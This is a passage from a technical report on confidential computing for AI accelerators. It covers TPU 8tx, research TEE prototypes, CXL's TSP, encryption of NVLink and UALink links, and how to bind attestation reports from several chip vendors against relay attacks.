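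In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, listed 8tx and the other three eighth-generation systems as "Coming soon". TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* found that Google's documentation still said customers could not attach TPUs to Confidential VMs.

Both companies call 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. In IT-Online's *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (2026), Mark Lohmeyer, who runs Google Cloud's AI infrastructure, says it brings this protection to cloud TPUs "for the first time". By then, Private AI Compute had been serving confidential requests on TPUs for a year, but only for Google's own products. Tom's Hardware interprets 8tx as a commercial version of that capability. The term "hardware-enforced" may also reflect a technical difference, because the earlier TPU servers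 seem to have relied on a locked-down operating system, while AMD's SEV keeps the host's software out of the VM's memory. The claim covers only TPUs, since cloud customers could already rent NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing.

### Why Google chose AMD's processor

Google normally prefers its own host processor for its eighth-generation TPUs. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, from the spring, describes the move to Axion, its Arm-based processor, as one of the improvements in TPU 8i. Google has not said why it did not use Axion for 8tx, so any explanation is an inference.

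The most likely reason is that Google already had a confidential computing system on x86 processors from AMD and Intel, but none on Axion. According to TechRadar, all of Google's supported Confidential VMs use AMD SEV or Intel TDX. Private AI Compute also uses AMD hardware, and AMD says Google's security experts have reviewed the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth. The first Axion uses Arm's Neoverse V2 core, which lacks the extension that Arm's confidential VMs need, although Google may use a later core in its TPU servers. Linux support for device assignment on Arm was also at an early stage in 2026.

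TechRadar also cites a more mundane explanation from the hardware site ServeTheHome, which tied the choice of this EPYC generation to the TPU's PCIe version and Google's testing schedule for 2027. That may be why Google did not wait for a newer AMD chip, but it does little to explain why it avoided Axion.

With AMD hosts, AMD controls the processor's root of trust, while Google presumably still controls the TPU's. A customer who rents 8tx from Google would therefore depend on AMD for the confidential VM and on Google for the accelerator, the server and possibly the verifier.

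TechRadar reports that select customers will be able to install 8tx in their own data centres, and that Oracle plans to offer TPUs on its cloud. Attestation would then let a model's owner check hardware that neither they nor Google controls, and an operator who wanted the weights would have to defeat the chips' security or persuade a chip maker to help. But Google's 2025 brief lists the physical security of its data centres among the protections for Private AI Compute, and a TPU in another company's building would not have that protection. Lohmeyer has argued that 8tx lowers the risk from people with physical access, even in third-party facilities, but outsiders can't test this until Google publishes the threat model.

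### Prototypes that leave the processor out

Most of the systems so far need a confidential VM on the host processor. Two research designs for data-centre accelerators avoid this by making the accelerator a complete TEE of its own.

In 2023, Vaswani and other researchers from Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company, described security features they had added to Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). These include engines that encrypt and decrypt data at the full speed of the PCIe link, and a hardware root of trust that attests the chip. The owners of the data and the model encrypt both before uploading them. Each owner can check the accelerator's evidence and then release their keys to it, so the host only stores and forwards ciphertext. Several companies that don't trust each other could train a model together this way.

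The IPU suits this design because it has a lot of memory on the chip. Data can stay encrypted everywhere else, so an attacker who taps the card's wiring sees only ciphertext. Vaswani and colleagues measured less than 5 percent overhead on standard training jobs. They used a development board, and the support in Graphcore's GC200 chip was experimental. The results show that the design can work, but not that customers can buy an attested IPU.

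Ascend-CC, a research prototype that Dhar and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea to Huawei's Ascend chips. These are neural processing units (NPUs), or accelerators designed for neural network arithmetic. The host allocates the accelerator's memory, then delegates it to the protected job and loses access until the job ends. Before a task runs, the NPU attests the task, including the model and the small programs that carry out its operations. The data owner can therefore check which computation the chip will perform as well as which firmware it runs. Huawei would still certify the chip's identity.

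Leaving the host processor out of the trusted computing base also removes its vendor and a great deal of software, but then nothing on the host may handle unencrypted data. Serving software normally splits the user's text into tokens and chooses each next token on the processor, so that work would have to move to the accelerator or the user's own machine. Most software for running large models assumes that the host can read its inputs, which may be one reason commercial products include the processor in the trusted computing base.

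### Trainium and Maia

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out Trainium, its AI accelerator, in servers that use its Nitro system. Nitro moves most of the hypervisor's work to separate AWS cards, and a security chip on the motherboard checks the server's firmware. AWS states that this design prevents its staff from logging in to a server and reading a customer's memory. NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine the claim.

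Nitro can sign a statement about the software that a customer's virtual machine started with, and anyone can check the signature against a root certificate that AWS publishes. A model owner can use this statement to release keys only to approved software. The measurements cover the virtual machine's start-up but not the Trainium chip's firmware, so the customer relies on AWS to have checked the firmware. AWS makes the accelerator, the Nitro hardware and the signing key, so this is a single-maker trust boundary.

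Microsoft's Maia accelerators are the hardest to assess. Microsoft has said that the first generation, Maia 100, can encrypt traffic between chips with AES-GCM, the cipher that IDE uses, and has presented this as a confidential computing feature. Link encryption does not identify the firmware at either end, and Microsoft does not appear to have published a way for customers to obtain signed measurements from a Maia chip. It uses the chips largely for its own services, so, as with Google's TPUs in 2025, the first verifier would probably be Microsoft itself.

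### NPUs inside phones and laptops

The NPU in a phone or a recent laptop is usually on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so an attacker can't swap in a counterfeit or tap a cable between them. The same company usually designs or integrates both and signs their firmware. The two therefore share a root of trust from the start, and a remote party can check the whole device at once.

Private AI Compute uses this kind of check in the other direction, on the phones that connect to it. The manufacturer burns a certificate chain into a protected part of the phone. Google's server sends a signed nonce with a timestamp, and the phone signs a new certificate chain that contains it. Google also checks the state of the device and the integrity of the app. The NCC review mentions no separate check of the phone's NPU, but it reports weaknesses in how the server validated these certificates, under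 the heading "Fragile and Possibly Insecure Verification of Android Client Attested Keys".

A start-up measurement may not include the NPU, even when the NPU and CPU share a chip. On Linux, the drivers for Intel's and AMD's laptop NPUs load the NPU's firmware after the operating system has started. The hardware checks the maker's signature on the firmware, but the boot record may not show which signed version the driver loaded, so a laptop running outdated NPU firmware could pass attestation.

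Protecting memory is harder. The NPU shares main memory with the processor, so a malicious app or a compromised operating system might read a model's weights directly or point the NPU at somebody else's data. Most phones can defend against this with TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides the chip into a normal world and a secure world. Each memory request carries a label for its world, and the hardware refuses normal-world requests for secure memory.

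To protect a model with TrustZone, trusted firmware must move the NPU into the secure world while the job runs, then return it to ordinary apps. The NPU's driver, or at least the part that submits jobs, must move too. Drivers are large and often flawed, and a flaw in this one would endanger everything else in the secure world, such as payment keys. TrustZone also does not define a standard attestation report, so each phone maker decides what evidence to offer and to whom.

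Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) adds a separate world for confidential VMs, which Arm calls realms. A table in memory records which world owns each page, and the processor checks every access against it. CCA also defines an attestation token. Its platform part describes the chip and its trusted firmware, and its realm part describes the VM's contents. A remote verifier can check both if it has reference values from the chip maker. However, the original architecture kept devices out of a realm's memory, so an app in a realm needs the later device assignment extensions to use the NPU directly.

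Designers could fill this gap by adapting TDISP to devices on the chip. TDISP assumes a card on a PCIe link, and many of its mechanisms protect that link. An on-chip NPU has no exposed link to encrypt, and the platform's own attestation can cover its identity and firmware. The adapted version should keep the rule that trusted firmware locks the NPU's settings before the confidential VM inspects them and gives the NPU access to its memory.

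The adaptation looks simplest on laptops, where Intel's and AMD's built-in NPUs already appear to software as PCIe devices. Phone makers would have to build an equivalent interface. A phone also switches its NPU between apps many times a second and powers it down to save battery, and each change could require locking and clearing the NPU again. A server that assigns an accelerator to one VM for weeks does this only once.

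The table lists who vouches for each system and how much an outsider can check.

| System | Root of trust | Verifier | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI Compute, CPU servers | AMD's processor | Google, through Borg Prime | Google's brief and public software record; AMD platform outside the scope of Anderson and colleagues |
| Private AI Compute, TPU servers | Google's Titan chip | Google | Google's brief and public software record; architecture review by Anderson and colleagues |
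| TPU 8tx | AMD for the host, presumably Google for the TPU | Not announced | AMD's press release and Google Cloud's product page |
| Graphcore IPU design (research prototype) | Security hardware for the IPU | Owners of the data and the model | Research paper with tests on a development board |
| Ascend-CC (research prototype) | The Ascend NPU | Owners of the data and the model | Research paper |
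| AWS Trainium under Nitro | AWS's Nitro hardware | The customer for the VM's software, AWS for the accelerator | AWS documentation and the 2023 NCC review |
| Microsoft Maia | Not described publicly | Probably Microsoft | Descriptions of link encryption |
| On-chip NPU with TrustZone | The device or chip maker's boot keys | The maker, or a service that accepts its certificates | Varies by maker, usually for the whole device |
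| On-chip NPU with CCA | The chip maker's platform key | Any party with the reference values | Arm's specifications; NPU access needs device assignment |

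## What changes with CXL and with links between accelerators?

In the designs described so far, an accelerator gets the host's data by sending requests over PCIe, and the IOMMU checks the address in each one. Compute Express Link (CXL), a newer connection, makes that check harder because it lets the processor and the accelerator keep copies of each other's memory. Large models add a separate complication because they run on many accelerators at once, which send data straight to each other over links that bypass the host.

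### What CXL adds to PCIe

CXL uses the same physical connection as PCIe. An industry body, the CXL Consortium, released the first version in 2019 and the newest, 4.0, in November 2025. The CXL Consortium's *Introducing the CXL 4.0 Specification* (2025) describes three protocols that share the link:

- CXL.io works much like PCIe. Software uses it to find and configure the device, and the device uses it for DMA.
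- CXL.cache lets the device keep copies of host memory in its own cache.
- CXL.mem lets the processor read and write memory on the device with ordinary instructions.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data in 64-byte blocks called lines. If two chips cache the same line and one changes it, the other has an outdated copy. Coherent hardware prevents this by invalidating the other chips' copies before one chip writes to a line. Over plain PCIe, no hardware tracks the copies on a device, so software has to refresh them. CXL hardware keeps the copies coherent, so a processor and an accelerator can take turns working on the same data without copying it back and forth.

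The Consortium sorts devices by the protocols they use.

| Type | Protocols | Typical device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CXL.io, CXL.cache | Network card that caches host memory |
| 2 | CXL.io, CXL.cache, CXL.mem | GPU or other accelerator with its own memory |
| 3 | CXL.io, CXL.mem | Memory expander |

An AI accelerator that connects over CXL is therefore normally a Type 2 device. The NVIDIA GPUs in the earlier sections connect over PCIe, so none of the three types applies to them. In December 2025, the CXL Consortium counted 57 Type 3 devices and only 8 Type 2 devices among the products that had passed its compliance tests. Its example of a caching device in use was a network card.

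### What a coherent device could reach

The IOMMU checks an ordinary DMA request by translating its address, but CXL.cache requests carry physical addresses, which need no translation. The device gets the translation from the IOMMU in advance, through Address Translation Services, and can then use it for any number of requests. PCIe devices can also use this feature, but they don't have to.

Suppose a VM shares one 4,096-byte page of prompts with a Type 2 accelerator, and the IOMMU returns the physical address 0x40000000. The accelerator's firmware should request only the 64 cache lines in that page, but compromised firmware could add 4,096 to the address and request the next page, which might belong to another customer. The IOMMU never returned that address, but the request skips translation, so only a separate check in the host on physical addresses can stop it.

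Caching also exposes the VM's activity. Before the processor writes to a line that the device has cached, it sends the device a message, called a snoop, to reclaim the copy. A malicious accelerator that caches a line holding a lock or a counter can record when the VM uses that line, without reading anything forbidden. It could also delay its reply to the snoop, which leaves the processor core waiting.

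CXL.mem creates the opposite risk. If the operating system places a VM's ordinary data in memory on the device, the device can return old or altered values, and the program will treat them as its own data. Encrypting the link does not prevent this, because the malicious device is at one end of the link and has the keys.

### CXL's IDE and the TEE Security Protocol

CXL has had its own form of IDE since version 2.0, released in 2020. It protects CXL.cache and CXL.mem traffic with the same cipher as PCIe IDE. Like PCIe's link streams, it exposes the data to any switch on the way. Its "skid" mode saves time by passing data on before the receiver has checked the authentication tag, while the stricter "containment" mode holds the data until the check succeeds.

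The TEE Security Protocol (TSP), named the Trusted Security Protocol in some Consortium documents, deals with the device itself. It first appeared in CXL 3.1, in November 2023. The slides for CXL 4.0 can make it look older because they list "Confidential Compute" among the additions in CXL 3.0. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 3.1* (Das Sharma and Wagh, 2023) described TSP as a way to bring directly attached memory devices inside a confidential VM's trust boundary, so it covered only Type 3 devices at first.

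The CXL Consortium's *Add support for HDM-DB targets with TSP* (2024), a change notice to CXL 3.1, describes much of the mechanism. In TSP, the initiator is the chip that requests data, and the target is the device that holds it.

1. The initiator authenticates the target and collects its evidence over SPDM, version 1.2 or newer.
2. The initiator asks which TSP features the target has, configures them and locks the target's settings.
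3. The target keeps a label for its memory, in pieces as small as one 64-byte line, that marks whether the contents belong to a confidential VM.
4. Every request carries a matching label. For example, MemRd is an ordinary read and MemRdTEE is a read on behalf of a confidential VM.
5. If the two labels disagree, the target can drop a write or answer a read with nothing but 1s.

The last step is possible but not guaranteed, because almost all TSP features are optional in the specification, as the CXL Consortium (2024) noted in changes to its compliance tests. The same changes added a table of the features that confidential computing requires. A buyer should ask whether a device supports the features in that table, because "supports TSP" on a data sheet doesn't guarantee that it does.

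CXL 3.2, from December 2024, extended TSP to memory for which the device tracks the cached copies, known as HDM-DB. Labels are harder to manage there because when a page passes from an ordinary VM to a confidential one, the processor may still have some of the page's lines cached under the old label. The target must recall every affected line before it changes the label or the contents. Some existing designs do not correct their records after a mismatch, so TSP lets a target declare this, and the initiator must then take extra steps such as flushing the caches.

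Whether TSP covers a coherent AI accelerator depends on the accelerator's role. CXL 3.1 recognised only hosts as initiators. CXL 3.2 added directly attached accelerators, so an accelerator can now request protected data from a memory device. The notice of the 3.2 changes still describes the targets as Type 3 memory expanders, which would leave out an accelerator whose own memory the host reads over CXL.mem.

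Other Consortium material suggests that TSP has wider coverage. In February 2025, the CXL Consortium (2025) listed "support for memory devices and accelerators" as a main TSP capability. CXL 4.0 lets an accelerator bundle several ports into one faster connection. One port handles the TSP and IDE controls for the whole bundle, which implies that accelerators use TSP. *Introducing Compute Express Link (CXL) 4.0* (Benavides and Wagh, 2025) mentions security in its subtitle but describes no change to TSP. Most likely, a Type 2 accelerator can take part in TSP in the newest version, and the Consortium has worked out the rules mainly for memory.

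TSP may not cover the forged address in the earlier example. A forged request from the accelerator's cache would arrive over CXL.cache, but all the new messages in the 3.2 notice belong to CXL.mem. Synopsys, which sells CXL designs to chip makers, does describe TSP as applying to both.

TSP works alongside TDISP, which still governs CXL.io, according to Synopsys. Solomon (2023) had expected much the same in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, when the Consortium was still developing its own extensions. A Type 2 accelerator would identify itself once over SPDM, lock its registers and DMA path under TDISP, and label its memory traffic under TSP.

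The 2024 notice excludes CXL switches from the threat model. It defers coverage of memory behind a switch to a future version, in which the initiator may have to encrypt data before sending it. This limits TSP's use in racks where many servers share a pool of memory.

For AI accelerators, TSP still seems to exist only as a specification. It needs chips built to CXL 3.1 or later, and in December 2025 the Consortium described CXL 3 silicon as still in development. Intel's Xeon 6 processors support CXL 2.0, according to Lenovo Press. The first generation of TDX Connect excludes devices that share the processor's cache.

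### Traffic that bypasses the host

A model with hundreds of billions of parameters usually doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, so serving software splits it across several. The GPUs exchange partial results many times for every token of output, and those results carry information about the user's prompt. On NVIDIA's servers, the results travel over NVLink, the company's own link between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches. They never cross the PCIe link to the host, so neither IDE nor a bounce buffer protects them.

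Customers with Hopper GPUs have to choose between protection and speed. In ordinary confidential mode, NVIDIA places NVLink and the switches outside the trust boundary, so a copy engine must encrypt data before it leaves one GPU and the receiving GPU must decrypt it. This slows some jobs. Protected PCIe mode leaves this traffic unencrypted and treats the links and switches as trusted. All the GPUs in a server must use the same mode.

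Protected PCIe works only in an air-cooled server with eight GPUs and four switches. The switches handle unencrypted data, so the VM needs evidence from them too, and NVIDIA's attestation for this mode measures the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. The mode does not protect against someone who taps the link. A customer raised that point in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, and the reply confirmed that a physical attacker could compromise the data. The person replying argued that analysers for a proprietary link are hard to obtain, that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and that the tampering might cause errors the user could detect. These obstacles make an attack harder but do not prevent it. The reply described the mode as an explicit trade-off between performance and security.

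Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink, but the feature arrived later than the chips. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer started a confidential VM with eight GPUs and found no NVLink and no public documentation. The reply was that an upcoming release would add it, and a customer later confirmed that eight B200s were working with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. By October 2026, Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, listed confidential configurations with one, two, four or eight Blackwell GPUs.

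The near line speed promised in the forum reply fits poorly with the slower training that Asad and Grunseid measured on B200s. Independent measurements are recent. When Tinfoil (2026), which serves models from confidential hardware, prepared its own benchmarks of Blackwell's protection in June 2026, it found no public ones.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to the January 2026 press article *Nvidia Rubin's rack-scale encryption signals a turning point for enterprise AI security*. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page claims that performance at that scale is close to unencrypted performance. The hardware began shipping in August 2026, but the B200's history is a reason to test the confidential mode before relying on it. For the previous generation of racks, which pair Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors, Super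 Protocol reports that support for "confidential bare metal" was announced on 21 October. With it, no confidential VM separates the customer from the operator's software, so the customer also has to build and harden the host operating system.

### UALink and the TPU's links

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink, backed by companies including AMD, Google, Intel and Microsoft. Version 1.0 connects up to 1,024 accelerators through switches. According to *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026), its designers first left security to higher software layers, then added a feature called UALinkSec before the 1.0 release.

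UALinkSec encrypts data at the sending accelerator and decrypts it only at the receiving one, so the switches forward ciphertext. According to *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025), the tenant's own TEE configures the encryption, to keep the tenant's data from the infrastructure provider as well as from other tenants. The operator's management software can also divide the accelerators into "virtual pods" that cannot exchange data with each other, but because the operator controls this division, a customer who distrusts the operator can't rely on it alone.

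The integrity check in UALinkSec is optional, which is a questionable choice. AES-GCM encrypts by combining the data with a secret stream of bits:

ciphertext = data ⊕ keystream

The symbol ⊕ means that a data bit flips wherever the keystream has a 1. If an attacker on the wire flips a ciphertext bit, the same bit flips in the decrypted data. In the usual number formats for AI, the top bit is the sign, so an attacker who can find that bit in a packet can turn 0.8 into −0.8 without learning either value. The authentication tag would reveal the change, but UALink's ordinary error-detecting code wouldn't, because it contains no secret and the attacker can recompute it.

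Version 2.0 of the UALink specifications, released in April 2026, includes in-network compute, which means the switches do part of the calculation as data passes through them (Converge Digest, *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance*, 2026). A switch normally has to read numbers from several accelerators to add them up, so this feature seems to conflict with encryption that the switch cannot undo. The UALink Consortium's *Specifications* page lists no security document that would resolve the question.

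UALinkSec is a specification, and Synopsys licenses a module for it to chip designers. But no hardware based on UALink 1.0 had reached the market when version 2.0 came out, according to *UALink 2.0 Targets NVIDIA's Grip on AI Interconnects*. UALinkSec also wouldn't do much for mixed hardware, because UALink, as Kalyanasundharam describes it, links "homogeneous" devices. Accelerators from different makers would generally still exchange data through the host or a network, and the confidential VM would have to decrypt the data from one and encrypt it again for the other.

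Google connects its TPUs with its own link, the Inter-Chip Interconnect. In the fourth generation, the link joins up to 4,096 chips in a grid where each chip has six neighbours, with optical switches between groups of chips. Data for a distant TPU passes through the TPUs in between. Google's accounts of Private AI Compute cover encrypted connections between servers, and the announcement of TPU 8tx covers the path between the host and the accelerators, but neither covers whether TPUs encrypt the traffic among themselves or authenticate their neighbours.

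### Eight valid reports and 28 pairs

Suppose a confidential VM attests each of its eight accelerators, and all eight reports have valid signatures, fresh nonces and approved firmware. An operator could still have routed the link between accelerators 3 and 4 through a ninth chip that copies all the traffic. The reports would not change, because each describes only the inside of one chip.

Encryption between the accelerators helps only if the intended chips alone hold the keys. If accelerators 3 and 4 each agree a key with whatever is at the other end of the wire, the ninth chip can agree a separate key with each of them and read their traffic. The VM can prevent this because it already has an authenticated SPDM session with every accelerator. It generates a key for 3 and 4 and sends it to them inside those sessions, so the ninth chip never receives it.

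If any of n accelerators may send data to any other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. With eight accelerators, the VM checks 8 device reports but has to set up 28 shared keys, or 56 if each direction has its own key. Alternatively, each accelerator can share a key with a switch, which decrypts each message and encrypts it again for the receiver.

| Accelerators | Device reports | Keys, one per pair | Keys through one switch | Reports including the switch |
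|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 8 | 9 |
| 72 | 72 | 2,556 | 72 | 73 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 1,024 | 1,025 |

The switch saves many keys in a large system, but it can read all the data, so it has to be inside the trust boundary. In a small system it may not save any keys. An eight-GPU Hopper server has four switches, each linked to every GPU, so keying each GPU with each switch would take 8 × 4 = 32 keys and 12 reports.

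A designer can also give all the accelerators one group secret, from which any two of them compute their own key:

key for A and B = KDF(group secret, A, B)

KDF here is a one-way function that turns a secret and some labels into a key. The VM then distributes one secret instead of 28, and each chip can compute a key when it needs one. But one compromised accelerator can compute the keys of every pair. Synopsys's UALink module includes key derivation of some kind, presumably because storing a separate key for each of 1,023 peers would take a lot of storage. NVIDIA has published little about how Blackwell GPUs get their NVLink keys, so an outsider can't tell which of these arrangements Blackwell uses.

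A model owner outside the VM needs evidence for all of this. The reports must come from eight different chips, which the owner can check by comparing device certificates, and they must show that link encryption is on. The owner also needs to know who distributed the keys, since an operator who distributed them could read the traffic. If the VM's own software distributed them, the evidence is the host processor's report on that software.

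Where the links are unencrypted, the verifier has to check the wiring instead. NVIDIA's verifier for Protected PCIe mode has a topology check that compares the switches listed in each GPU's report with the GPUs listed in each switch's report. This catches a missing or substituted chip, but not a passive tap on the wire, which appears in neither list.

The links between GPUs can also change after attestation. Management software for NVLink systems divides GPUs into partitions and can move a GPU from one to another. According to NVIDIA's driver notes, a GPU moved in the default mode needs a reset, so the VM has to attest it again. The notes also describe Trusted NVLink Partition Mode, a setting for moving GPUs between partitions, apparently without that reset. A verifier that accepts unencrypted links should therefore also check which partition mode the server uses.

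## How can proofs from several vendors be combined into one decision?

Valid reports from eight accelerators do not show how the accelerators are connected, and a report from the host processor does not show which accelerator it is communicating with. This gap is harder to close when different companies made the chips. In a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU, the processor signs its report with a key that AMD certified, in AMD's layout. The GPU signs its report with a key that chains to NVIDIA's root certificate, in the format SPDM defines. The owner of the weights can check the processor's report with AMD's certificates and send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's verification service, but each check covers only one chip.

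### Two good reports from two servers

Suppose a data-centre operator wants to steal a model's weights. Server A has a genuine AMD processor, which runs the model owner's confidential VM, but its accelerator card has doctored firmware that copies everything it receives. Server B has a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware.

The owner sends a fresh nonce and asks for both reports. The operator collects the processor's report from A, forwards the nonce to B and collects the GPU's report there. Both reports are fresh and validly signed, and all the measurements match, so the owner releases the decryption key. The VM in A then decrypts the weights and sends them to the doctored card.

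This is a relay attack, and it needs no forged signature or stolen key. It works if the VM leaves the owner to verify the reports and sends its data to whichever card is in the slot. To prevent it, a designer has to bind the reports to each other, and there are three common ways to do this.

The simplest method is to send the same nonce to both chips, which rules out old reports. But the nonce isn't secret, and the operator can pass it to any chip in the building, so a shared nonce shows that two chips answered the same request without showing that they are connected.

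The VM can also tie the GPU's report to its own. AMD's and Intel's processors let a VM put 64 bytes of its choice into the report that the processor signs. The VM collects the GPU's report first, then asks the processor to sign a report that contains this value:

report data = SHA-512(nonce ‖ VM's public key ‖ GPU's report)

The symbol ‖ means "joined end to end", and SHA-512 produces 64 bytes. The owner recomputes the hash from the items that arrived. If the operator swapped in another GPU's report after the VM computed its hash, the result won't match. A VM can hash the GPU's device key instead of the whole report, which ties the VM to a particular card rather than a single report. Neither version helps if the operator swaps the report before it reaches the VM, because the VM then hashes data from the wrong GPU.

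The VM's public key is included so that the owner can encrypt the model's decryption key to it, and only this VM can then decrypt that key. Without the public key, the operator could send the owner two valid reports and receive the decryption key directly.

The remaining binding is an SPDM session between the VM and the card, with the measurements requested inside it. Only the chip that signs the handshake gets the session keys, so the doctored card in A could forward messages to the GPU in B but could not decrypt them.

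| What the operator tries | One nonce | GPU's report hashed into the VM's report | SPDM session that ends in the VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the VM yesterday's GPU report | Stops it | No effect | Stops it |
| Replaces the GPU's report, on its way from the VM to the owner, with a fresh one from another GPU | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Has a genuine GPU elsewhere answer for the card that will receive the weights | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

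No binding works if the operator can change the software in the VM, because altered software could skip the session and hash any report. The owner doesn't see the session and has to infer it from the VM's measurement in the processor's report and from knowing that software with this measurement sends nothing to a card until the card has passed attestation inside a session. The owner therefore has to read that software or trust someone who has.

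Even with all three bindings, the owner does not learn where the GPU is. An operator could carry the PCIe traffic over a long cable or a network to a genuine GPU in another building. The weights would stay encrypted in transit and reach approved firmware, so the attack on the link would fail. But an owner who also worries about people with physical access to the GPU needs separate evidence of its location.

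### Who judges the reports

A confidential VM can verify its own devices. Software in the VM compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's signed reference values and refuses to use a card that fails. The owner checks only the processor's report, using the measurement in it to approve the VM's software. The trusted computing base grows only by the checking code and the process that keeps its reference values current, because the VM already handles the weights and NVIDIA already signs the GPU's firmware.

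The drawback is that the owner receives a conclusion without the evidence behind it. If NVIDIA later withdraws a firmware release, the owner has no stored report to recheck. Each update to the checking code also changes the VM's measurement, so the owner must approve a new image.

Alternatively, one outside verifier can receive every chip's proof. It has to parse every maker's format and keep every maker's reference values. Its operator becomes part of the trusted computing base for all the chips, since a corrupt verifier could approve any of them. An owner can run the verifier personally, or limit what its operator can do by putting the verifier inside its own TEE, as two research designs from 2026 do.

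*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) adapts the idea to Kubernetes, software that places programs on the machines of a cluster. The GPU's evidence goes into the machine's combined attestation report. A Certificate Distribution Service, which runs in confidential VMs, sends a nonce and checks the processor's signature and certificates, the firmware version, the GPU's evidence, and whether the VM's launch measurement is on a list of approved values. It then issues a certificate for a key that the program generated inside its VM.

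Other programs in the cluster accept connections only from holders of these certificates and do not repeat the checks. Renewing a certificate requires a new attestation, so a machine whose firmware is now below the minimum version loses access when its certificate expires.

Somebody has to check the service itself before it can check anything else. In C8s, the cluster's operator does this once, by hand, and signs the list of approved software. An outside customer should therefore read that list, which the service provides from inside its VM, rather than assume that everything on it is harmless. Asad and colleagues also trust the company that houses the machines not to attack the hardware physically, although they distrust the same company when it runs the hypervisor.

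In *EnclaveX*, the owner attests a service that runs in its own TEE and then gives it a policy. When the confidential VM boots, a module in its kernel asks the GPU driver to attest the GPU. The service receives the reports from the VM and the GPU and, if both satisfy the policy, issues a signing key to the module. This step is also meant to ensure that only one copy of the VM can use the identity tied to that key.

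Before the service releases any secrets, the kernel module hashes the AI program, signs the hash with its new key and sends it to the service. The service supplies the decryption keys if the program is on the owner's list. This stage is needed because Kubernetes administrators can open a command line inside a confidential VM and read the program's keys, even if the VM and GPU are both valid. *EnclaveX* gives the keys only to the approved program and disables the kernel features that would copy its memory to a file. The kernel, with its custom module, is part of the trusted computing base.

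In a third arrangement, each maker's verifier checks that maker's chip, and the relying party combines the results. NVIDIA's service can wrongly approve a GPU but cannot affect the processor's result. The owner does not have to trust any new company, though NVIDIA's online service and its signing key are new points of failure. The connection between the chips is the weak point because neither verifier receives both reports, so the relying party has to check the bindings.

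Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, in *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, a 2023 announcement by Intel and NVIDIA engineers, described two ways to do this with Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service:

- In the combined option, software in the VM gets a nonce from Intel's service and passes it through the driver to the GPU. It sends both sets of evidence to Intel, which checks the processor's and forwards the GPU's to NVIDIA. NVIDIA returns a signed token. Intel verifies that token and places it inside a signed token of its own.
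- In the separate option, the software calls Intel about the processor and NVIDIA about the GPU, and the relying party receives two tokens.

Yeluri and colleagues recommended the combined option because it needs only one call. It also has a security advantage. A relying party that receives two separate tokens must establish that they describe the same server, and a careless one might accept a processor's token from server A with a GPU's token from server B. In the combined option, Intel's service is responsible for the pairing. The relying party can still check NVIDIA's signature on the inner token, so it could detect a GPU approval forged by Intel.

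Protection against a relay comes from running Intel's client and NVIDIA's driver inside the VM, where the processor's report can cover them. The shared nonce does not rule out a relay in either option. H100 support in Intel's service was planned for the first half of 2024, and the announcement described a key broker that releases model and data keys only after both chips pass.

### A common format for device evidence

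A verifier that handles chips from several vendors needs either a parser for each vendor's format or a format they share. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT), which the IETF published as RFC 9711 in April 2025, is a set of claims, or labelled values such as a nonce or a hardware model, and is normally signed. A token can carry either evidence or a verifier's result, and it can hold submodules, each with its own claims, for the parts of a larger system. NVIDIA's and Intel's attestation services both return their results as EATs.

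RFC 9711 leaves most claims optional, so two valid tokens may have almost nothing in common. A profile narrows the choice of claims for a particular purpose. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes one for devices that a host assigns to a confidential VM, and calls the result a Device Assignment Token.

In version 10 of their draft, from June 2026, the token contains a profile identifier, a nonce of 8 to 64 bytes, and one submodule for each device. The submodule for a device that supports SPDM can hold:

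- measurements, each labelled with one of SPDM's types, such as mutable firmware or device mode;
- the device's certificate chains;
- the device's signatures, with both nonces and the message transcript, so that an outsider can repeat the check;
- the opening messages that settled the SPDM version and algorithms;
- the TDISP interface report, if the VM has locked or started the interface.

A submodule must contain measurements or certificates, and everything else is optional. A token with measurements but no device signature is therefore valid, and its reader has to trust the VM to report the measurements accurately. The sample token in the draft has no device signatures. Poirier and colleagues state that the format adds no security constraints beyond SPDM's own, and that others must choose and enforce any further ones.

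A smaller gap is that version 10 numbers a device's measurements only from 1 to 239, while SPDM reserves the higher numbers. The invented accelerator in the worked SPDM example reported its debug state in block 254, so a verifier would have to find that block in the signed transcript, which the token might not include.

The draft also has a submodule for older PCIe cards that cannot attest themselves. It requires only the vendor and device numbers from the card's configuration registers, but can include other registers. The card does not sign any of this, and the hypervisor can normally control what a VM reads from those registers, so the entry proves nothing about the card. It is meant to let operators keep existing cards in use while they bring in newer ones.

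The draft covers SPDM devices on PCIe and leaves on-chip devices for later, so it does not yet suit built-in accelerators such as the NPU in a phone. It defines no submodule for CXL, although it sets out how others can define one. It also excludes moving a running VM to another server, because SPDM doesn't address that.

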